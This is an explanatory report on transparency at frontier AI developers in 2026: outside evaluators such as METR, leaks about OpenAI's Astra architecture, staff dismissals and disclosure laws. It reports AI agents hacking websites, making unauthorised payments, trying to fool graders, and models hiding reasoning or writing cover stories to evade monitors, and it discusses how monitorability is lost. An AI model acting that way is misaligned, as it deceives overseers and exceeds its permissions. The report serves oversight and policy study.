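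That reply is believable, partly because METR has contradicted companies in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One of its criticisms was that the company relied on a small staff survey. METR published this while it still wanted access from Anthropic, which later gave it more. But a company that welcomes criticism of a survey might react differently to a finding that it should stop selling a model.

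An outside reviewer can check a company's conclusions without checking whether the company was right to withhold information. When reviewing an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For the February report, METR saw some of the non-public evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. Readers who see that a report was externally reviewed may wrongly assume that someone also approved the omissions.

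In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. It announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access", and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025 and helps clients adopt Claude. That relationship gives readers a reason to want to see the evidence behind Accenture's findings, though it doesn't make those findings wrong.

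Another weakness of all these arrangements is that developers take part voluntarily. A company that expects to look bad can decline, so finding no problems at the companies METR has studied would provide little evidence about the others.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She first argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may show only that the developer trained the model to do well on it. As a result, most of companies' safety claims are too vague to verify.

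Cotra's next premise is that lasting safety will require industry-wide technical standards. To write them, people need to know what each company does now and how well it works, which they don't yet know. She concludes that investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence before they try to certify anything.

Investigators could produce that evidence and show it only to companies and regulators. Cotra prefers publication partly because developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. She reports that people who tried to set up private sharing between companies found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Publication also brings in scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain less than company staff from moving fast. It also lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company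 to get away with hiring a friendly one.

This reasoning is strongest for evidence about safety techniques. If METR published a detailed account of how one company monitors its agents, others could copy the good parts, and the first company would lose little. The reasoning applies less easily to the question METR studied at Anthropic. A rival could use the same evidence both to judge the danger of faster research and to speed up its own, so publication would bring the harm McCandlish fears along with the benefit Cotra wants.

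Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited staff time will prevent full transparency. For the August investigation, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still believes a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That may be nearly true of what the agents did, but much less so of why they did it, because she could search all of their reasoning and readers have only a few dozen excerpts. Cotra has a stake in the argument because she works for METR, though she writes that the views are her own.

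### The case for opening all the research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, wants to go much further. Its *Plan A* proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each can take its time without fearing that the other will cut corners. The agreement would rest on what the group calls total research transparency. As Cotra describes it, everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. The trained weights would remain secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

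Cotra would like to see this happen. Her argument runs as follows:

- Nobody can say in advance which facts about a model's training will turn out to matter for safety.
- Under current rules an investigator has to say so anyway, in order to justify each question, and will therefore miss dangers that nobody has foreseen.
- If all research were open, scientists could look for such dangers and discuss them with anyone from the first day, so they would agree sooner on which practices are unsafe.
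- Once they had agreed, enforcement would be easy, because anybody could look at what a company was doing. Researchers at rival companies would have both the expertise and the motive to report a violation.

Cotra adds that openness would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into a model that a government or an army depends on.

She grants that the sacrifices would be enormous, because the world's most powerful companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors, and describes METR's work as a prototype.

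Bostrom's point that a careful developer needs its lead is a serious objection to the full proposal, which would give everybody the leader's methods. The treaty in *Plan A* is meant to solve this problem, since a developer doesn't need a lead if its rivals have also agreed to slow down. The deal therefore has to come first, because companies that opened their research before it was in force would bring their competitors closer without restraining them. Even afterwards, developers in countries outside the deal could read everything and ignore the limits.

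Open research also raises practical objections. Anthropic fears that malicious actors could use some of its safety information. Letting anybody fine-tune a frontier model would increase the risk of misuse, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Somebody would also have to check that nobody was hiding research, since a company or government could keep its most valuable project off the shared system. Regulators might look for hidden projects by tracking large groups of chips, but that would require inspections as well as transparency.

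Showing the evidence to a small official audience would avoid most of these drawbacks. Mowshowitz regrets the redactions in the November assessment but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all, and he suggests Congress should see the full version. Legislators could then check METR's judgment without giving Anthropic's methods to its rivals. But this would not create the scientific debate Cotra wants, because few legislators could assess the evidence, and they could not discuss it openly.

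### Tests by governments and by rivals

Government institutes already receive information that the public does not. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their published reports covered what the models could do in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but not how the companies had trained them. In 2025 OpenAI went further and let the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, examine unreleased safeguards, internal policies, and versions of its models trained not to refuse. According to OpenAI, the institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The public received a short summary, which was sensible because the full reports would have helped people get around the safeguards.

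An institute of this kind has advantages over a non-profit. It doesn't need donations, and it can use secret knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. It can also compare companies, as the British institute did when it measured how often two models tried to cheat on its tests. METR's August report cites an incident report from the institute as evidence that agents from other companies had also improvised message boards. Without outside testers, the public might have thought that only OpenAI had this problem.

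However, governments have a stake in the race. Officials who believe their country must stay ahead of China may hesitate to publish a finding that would slow a national champion. The British institute's access has also depended largely on companies' cooperation, so it has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with them.

Developers have tested each other's models at least once. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Neither company had to reveal how it trained its models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often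 but made more mistakes.

At about the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Cotra argues that rivals have the skill to find faults that others would miss, but a company benefits from that skill only if it lets them use its model heavily, which is also how a rival would copy it.

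### How long an answer stays useful

In the spring assessment, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all told METR that they did not use architectures that let a model reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, instead of ordinary language. This seems especially reassuring because if a model reasoned mainly in neuralese, monitors could no longer catch misconduct by reading its chain of thought.

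The companies gave that answer in early 2026, and it covers only the models they had then. By December, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, OpenAI was selling a later version of Astra, and Google had released Gemini 4. New architectures usually arrive with new models, so the answer's reliability depends more on how many models have followed than on how much time has passed. If each new generation had, hypothetically, a 10% chance of adopting such a design, a reader could be 90% confident that the answer still held after one generation but only 66% confident after four. Faster research would make such answers go out of date sooner. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, an answer that once held for a year may hold for only about six months.

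Later evidence partly confirms the earlier answer for OpenAI. The July transcripts that METR read there contained long chains of thought in more or less ordinary English, so the two models involved still did much of their reasoning in words. This doesn't rule out additional reasoning that never appeared in the text, and it doesn't cover Astra, whose system card gives no information about its architecture.

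METR or a regulator could ask the same yes-or-no question about the architecture of every new model. A company can't plausibly claim not to know its own architecture, so a refusal to repeat an earlier "no" would be suspicious. Answering "no" reveals almost nothing to competitors, but answering "yes" would show them that the approach works well enough to use. A company would therefore have the strongest commercial reason to stop answering just when the answer had become important for safety.

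## What leaks and employees have revealed

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described an architectural technique that OpenAI had not disclosed. The technique reportedly improved Astra's performance but also meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the story relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who called the technique "recurrent depth". A few months earlier, OpenAI had told METR that its models did not reason in neuralese, so safety researchers wanted to know whether that was about to change.

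### How recurrent depth works

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes a set of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which works on the result of the one before. The number of layers, called the model's depth, limits how many steps in a row it can compute before it has to write something. If a problem needs more steps, the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next steps. The chain of thought is so useful to a monitor partly because the model can't reach the answer to a hard problem without writing.

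With recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, the model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. Suppose a model has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Its depth is

10 + (3 × 20) + 10 = 80 steps,

although it has only 40 layers' worth of parameters. If a problem needs 400 steps in a row, an ordinary 40-layer model has to go through its stack at least ten times, writing a token each time. The looped model needs only five passes, so a monitor may have half as much to read. Real models don't use their depth this neatly, but the example shows the commercial appeal, which is better performance from a smaller and cheaper model.

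*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* compares a looped model that runs 32 layers twice with an ordinary model that runs 64 layers once. Both take 64 steps, so they have the same depth, and according to the post, there is no apparent reason why the looped model should be harder to monitor. But looping makes depth easier to add, because a developer can run the same layers again without making the model larger.

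### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents in August, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways anyone had been able to work out what happened at Hugging Face.

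Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within two days. He wrote that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised to share more about Astra's architecture later. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

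Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and Kahn reported that he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. This comes close to confirming the leak, since limiting a technique implies using it. Yet Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, wrote that OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting. OpenAI told her that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company had not intended this. OpenAI therefore seems to dispute the claim that the technique hides the model's thinking. Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, also questioned whether looping and hidden reasoning were related at all.

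Pachocki's figure is reassuring if it means that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little without writing out its reasoning. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure, because the company has never published the depth of either model. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it plotted the computing used by its smaller models as a fraction of an undisclosed total.

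A model's depth is also only a rough guide to what it can do without a chain of thought, since a better model may get more out of each step. OpenAI reports in the Astra system card that the model can do far more tasks this way than its predecessors. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could manage without a chain of thought had grown about tenfold.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to compare such claims. It adapts a measure from Google DeepMind researchers that estimates how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood has proposed that companies disclose how much of this hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Rivals would learn something about the design from one number per model, but much less than from a description of the layers.

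### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI published more about the effects than about the architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra came out, stated that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card reported how often each model could follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the chain of thought ran to about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

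OpenAI said in the card that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain this increase in control. It was also fairly confident that no grader had put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, a problem it had found in earlier models. But the first assurance covers only the model's control over what it writes, not its ability to solve problems without writing, where recurrent depth would be expected to help.

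A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), supports this distinction. Pachocki and other researchers found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

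Pachocki was therefore at least partly right that the problem did not depend on architecture. Every developer pretrains its models to lower perplexity, so all of them may be losing the ability to monitor their models, even if none uses a secret technique. The people who first raised the alarm focused on the cause that had leaked and paid less attention to this shared one.

This account is much fuller than what outsiders had in September, but it hasn't settled the original question. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing the leak. In the post, draganover asks every frontier lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

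### How a rumour can feed a race

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about OpenAI's rivals. They feared that OpenAI had made the technique respectable, and that other companies would take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki similarly warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

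Secrecy can make such a race more likely. A rival that reads about the leak learns that OpenAI has probably used recurrent depth in its best model, but not how much the technique helped or how many times OpenAI looped the layers. If the rival assumes that the technique explains most of Astra's success, it may loop its own layers many more times than OpenAI did. In the Khrushchev example, the United States likewise built missiles to match an arsenal that barely existed.

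The leak also gave competitors a promising idea without giving safety researchers the details they needed to judge whether OpenAI had used it cautiously. In his reply, Pachocki tried to publish the limit without revealing the method, but rivals could not easily rely on a limit they couldn't verify.

OpenAI could have calmed its rivals by publishing how much recurrence improved Astra, but only if the improvement was small, because a large one would have given them more reason to copy it. Rivals may therefore take OpenAI's silence as a sign that the technique is valuable. It is only a prediction that they would copy it, and they might have tried looping anyway, since researchers had discussed it openly for years.

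In an essay published three days after the launch, Pachocki conceded that building defences against other AI was a strong argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. But he added that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### What the 2025 paper asked for

Pachocki had helped to write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper argued that readable reasoning was a valuable but fragile aid to safety, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. As Constantin notes, it also asked developers to evaluate how well their models could be monitored and to report the results.

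OpenAI did much of what the paper asked. It reported a long series of tests, including unflattering results that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. It also wrote that it would not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned, though it left the details of its approach for later. The paper also asked developers to think about their decisions on architecture, but OpenAI has not explained which ones it made for Astra or how it expected them to affect the model's reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see that monitorability fell but can't judge whether OpenAI accepted part of the fall in exchange for performance.

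*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI depends heavily on reading the chain of thought and has no promising backup plan. OpenAI is working on alternatives, such as monitoring the model's internal activity directly. If those succeed, it will matter less whether the chain of thought is readable. Until then, the case for disclosing architectural choices is stronger than it was when they mostly interested rivals.

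### What employees risked in 2024

The person who told The Information about Astra remained anonymous. OpenAI's past agreements with its staff help explain why an employee might want anonymity.

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, had left without signing and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the promise from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

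The threat in the agreements could discourage criticism without ever being carried out. Before the story broke, outsiders could easily have taken former employees' silence to mean that they had few complaints. Nobody can now calculate how much criticism the agreements prevented.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Six of them did not give their names. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

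- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories wanted these promises partly because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were legal. Their last request is the hardest for a company racing its competitors to accept, because it would let an employee decide when a safety concern outweighs a trade secret.

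### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised the same problem two years later. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, reporting that they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they published a letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

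*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what each person had done. OpenAI also sent staff a memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

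Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

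The two accounts are partly compatible, since the researchers could have shared material that OpenAI regarded as confidential while sincerely believing that their work required it. To decide who was right, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, who received it and what OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish the material, but it could describe the kind of information involved or let somebody independent examine the case. METR may know what it received, but its confidentiality agreements probably limit what it can say.

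Korbak and Balesni are credible witnesses on monitoring. They are the 2025 paper's first two authors, and OpenAI still credited Korbak as an author on its November study. They had also publicly supported Pachocki's reassurances about Astra a month before the news of their dismissal. People looking to embarrass the company would be unlikely to do that. Still, they have an interest in clearing their names, and their expertise in monitoring doesn't show that they followed the company's rules.

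Competition gives OpenAI a plausible reason to be strict about leaks. METR has held confidential information from several rivals at once, and Balesni's work involved dealing directly with competitors. In both cases, a company could want to prevent leaks without wanting to suppress a safety concern. But if staff can't tell which conversations will get them dismissed, they will probably have fewer conversations of every kind. The researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", including in ways that had been an integral part of their work.

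This could also weaken other kinds of evidence. METR's August investigation relied on talks with nine OpenAI researchers, and investigators learn less from people who worry about saying too much. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

### How much protection employees have

Employees can often express an opinion under their own names, as Hubinger did at Anthropic when he warned that AI might kill everyone. But showing the evidence behind such an opinion usually means sharing confidential material, and a company can dismiss them for that. The public therefore tends to hear insiders' conclusions without the facts needed to check them.

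The 2024 reforms removed one penalty for criticism after leaving. The three dismissed researchers could criticise OpenAI openly within days, whereas under the old terms they might have lost their vested shares for doing so. But the reforms did not create a general right to reveal confidential safety findings, and the law protects only some disclosures. Skilled researchers can usually find another job, which makes dismissal less frightening, though a reputation for leaking would put off many employers.

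Anonymity offers more immediate protection, but it weakens the evidence. If only 20 people know about a feature of a model's design, a precise account of it could identify the source. Anonymous sources therefore have reason to leave out the names, dates and numbers that would help others confirm the story. Readers also can't tell whether the source worked on the model or heard about it secondhand, or whether she has an unrelated grievance against the company.

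In the argument over Astra, the OpenAI employees who gave their names defended the company's approach, while the person who revealed the technique stayed anonymous. Employees can agree with their company publicly at less risk than they can disagree, so counting named statements would overstate how united the staff were.

### Staff who fear unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

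The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several feared executives would put profits before safety.

Two dozen sources can't show how common a view is, though they are a lot for a news story. In a combined workforce of 10,000, for example, a reporter would find 25 sources if 5% of employees held the view and one in 20 of those talked to her. She would also find 25 if half of them held it but only one in 200 of those talked. Mills quoted people inside and outside the companies, so some of the sources may not have been employees. Frightened employees also have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones do.

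The number of sources matters less for a specific claim about what a model did. One person who saw a model write a false account of its reasoning is enough to establish that it happened, if she is truthful and understood what she saw, and people who only heard the story from her add no further evidence. Readers of Mills's report can't tell which sources were direct witnesses and which were repeating what colleagues had told them.

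Published evidence makes the claim about cover stories more believable. In one test described in the Astra card, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then answered correctly. Because Astra was following an instruction, the test doesn't show that it deceives monitors of its own accord. The question was also easy, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for hard problems inside unrelated text. But OpenAI did see some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew about the monitor. The anonymous sources describe similar conduct in stronger models but don't say whether those models were told to do it.

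The companies' replies also partly support the report. Neither reply that Mills published denied that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Very capable unreleased models certainly exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

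Insiders' views may still be a poor guide to what customers will experience. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours with the consumer plan with the highest usage limit, which would allow about 3 million in the same time. People who use that much computing on stronger models see abilities and failures that ordinary users don't. They can therefore give a better account of what is happening inside the companies, but their fears could be less relevant to a cheaper product with more safeguards.

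### Should the public get the model first?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that companies should not be able to use unreleased models in private for long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel proposes that the public have access to the model during the wait, which would last at least 90 days.

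Patel doesn't want companies to release every model as soon as they finish training it. They could take time to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. He hopes the rule would help developers find alignment problems, alert governments, prevent one company from gaining too much power, and make racing less attractive.

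Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if nothing changes. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, legal questions and customer features, which slows a company's research. A company that thinks reaching superintelligence first will earn far more than selling its current model has little reason to do that work. It may also want to avoid the public anger that each release could cause as AI takes over more jobs.

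One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, because a hidden fault could spread to every later model. This reply is convincing when the fear is that the model can't be controlled, which is mostly what Mills's sources described. It is less convincing when the fear is misuse, because a model that a determined stranger could persuade to design a pathogen might be reasonably safe if only a few vetted researchers could use it.

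Under the rule, public use would also test the model on the wrong work. If the public version refuses to do AI research, millions of users could discover that it lies about finished tasks or ignores limits on its access, but they couldn't see how it behaves when it writes training code for another model. Vetted outside researchers would need a less restricted version to study that.

A ninety-day wait may be too short for some faults to become known. The public heard about the Medicare breach after 97 days and the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment after about 110. The comparison is rough, because those agents were working for OpenAI and had no ordinary users watching them. Users of a public model might notice faults sooner.

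The effect on the race is harder to predict. Competitors could distill a public model, which could shrink a careful developer's lead. Refusing questions about AI research would not stop them from copying the model's other abilities. But Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms can restrain each other more easily if they quickly see each other's progress. Patel's rule would prevent a company from secretly building several generations of models, using each to help build the next. The rule would have to bind the whole industry to do much good, because a company that adopted it alone would fall behind.

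A rule on models helping to build their successors would also have to define what counts as help. Fortune reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. High-level research planning made up a minimal share of what researchers delegated. A rule covering only planning would therefore leave most of the current help unrestricted, while one covering every bug fix would force researchers to use older models for nearly all their work. The rule would also need to cover training data, since OpenAI used some internal models to write Astra's training data.

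A company could break the rule without leaving a trace in the finished model. Regulators could demand logs of which model did which work, but a company's own researchers would probably notice a breach first. They would need a safe way to report it.

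## What laws and courts force developers to disclose

Since August 2025, laws have required developers of general-purpose AI models to disclose some facts about those models, first in the European Union and then in California. New York will follow in January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. These laws give regulators much more information than they give the public. Copyright lawsuits have also exposed facts about training that developers had kept to themselves.

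| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | California AB 2013 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public gets | Summary of training content | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summary of training data on 12 topics | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| What officials get | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Nothing | Incident reports within 72 hours |
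| Trade secrets | Officials must keep them confidential | Developer may redact them but must explain why | No exemption | Developer may redact them |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under consumer law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU could fine a company with annual sales of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

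### What the European Union requires

The technical documentation that the EU requires covers a model's architecture, number of parameters, computing, training methods and data. OpenAI withheld nearly all of this information when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The company must now show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but the public still can't see it.

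Developers of the most capable models must also assess extreme risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each new model, including a high-level description of its architecture and training. Constantin points out that they also report how well the model can be monitored, which researchers had only recommended in 2025. OpenAI has signed the code, so European officials may already know whether Astra loops its layers.

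The code gives developers between two and 15 days to file a first incident report, depending on the harm. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. If the breach was serious enough and fell under European law, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Australia. The code would not have required it to tell the Australian government.

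Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month.

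Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never intended to release. It is weaker for any model that was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it. If the lawyers are right, European officials will have the least power over unreleased models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

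### What a reader can learn from one training summary

OpenAI's training summary for Astra is a good test of what the EU's public form achieves. The summary names the three earlier models that supplied synthetic data. This is its most useful disclosure for safety, because researchers who learn of a fault in one of those models can check whether Astra inherited it.

The size range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, is much less informative. It would cover models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, even though the second would have taken about nine times as much computing to pretrain if both had the same number of active parameters.

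A novelist will not find out whether OpenAI used her book. The form asks for the main web domains, which OpenAI did not list, and even that list would not show which books were on those domains.

Someone deciding whether to trust Astra with a code repository learns even less from the form, which covers data from every stage of training but has no question about graders.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

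California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers don't have to publish how much computing they used, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law covers a particular model. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to these definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

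When a large developer releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish all of this in a system card. The law doesn't require it to disclose anything about data, architecture, rewards or training environments.

SB 53 makes a developer's promises more binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules make it harder to drop a precaution quietly when a rival gets ahead. The law also gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to promise less.

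Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would probably protect what Anthropic wrote in February 2026 about how it trained its models, if nobody at the company knew about its larger grading error at the time. The rule applies only to statements, so it does not penalise silence.

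Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries stay confidential, and developers don't have to publish a report on a model they never release.

### Which incidents count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

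- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal don't appear to have come close to either threshold, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

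The fourth category might cover the Hugging Face case, because some of the agents were trying to fool OpenAI's grader. OpenAI could argue that a grader is not a control or a form of monitoring, or that the deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California's public records law exempts these reports. The first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, but it will be anonymised.

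New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does, at 72 hours. The state amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the two laws are now alike in most other respects. The public would not routinely learn under either law that an agent had broken into a website.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than an unmarked omission, but the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret, and nobody outside the company automatically receives the full version to check that decision.

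### Protection for employees

SB 53 also protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass what they learn to their directors every quarter.

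The burden of proof favours the employee. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law may help others. A pretraining engineer who notices something alarming may fall outside it. This part of the law does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not have covered the source of the Astra leak, and probably would not have covered the three dismissed OpenAI researchers' dealings with METR. Many safety findings, such as the discovery that a model's reasoning was accidentally exposed to a grader, would not amount to a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe.

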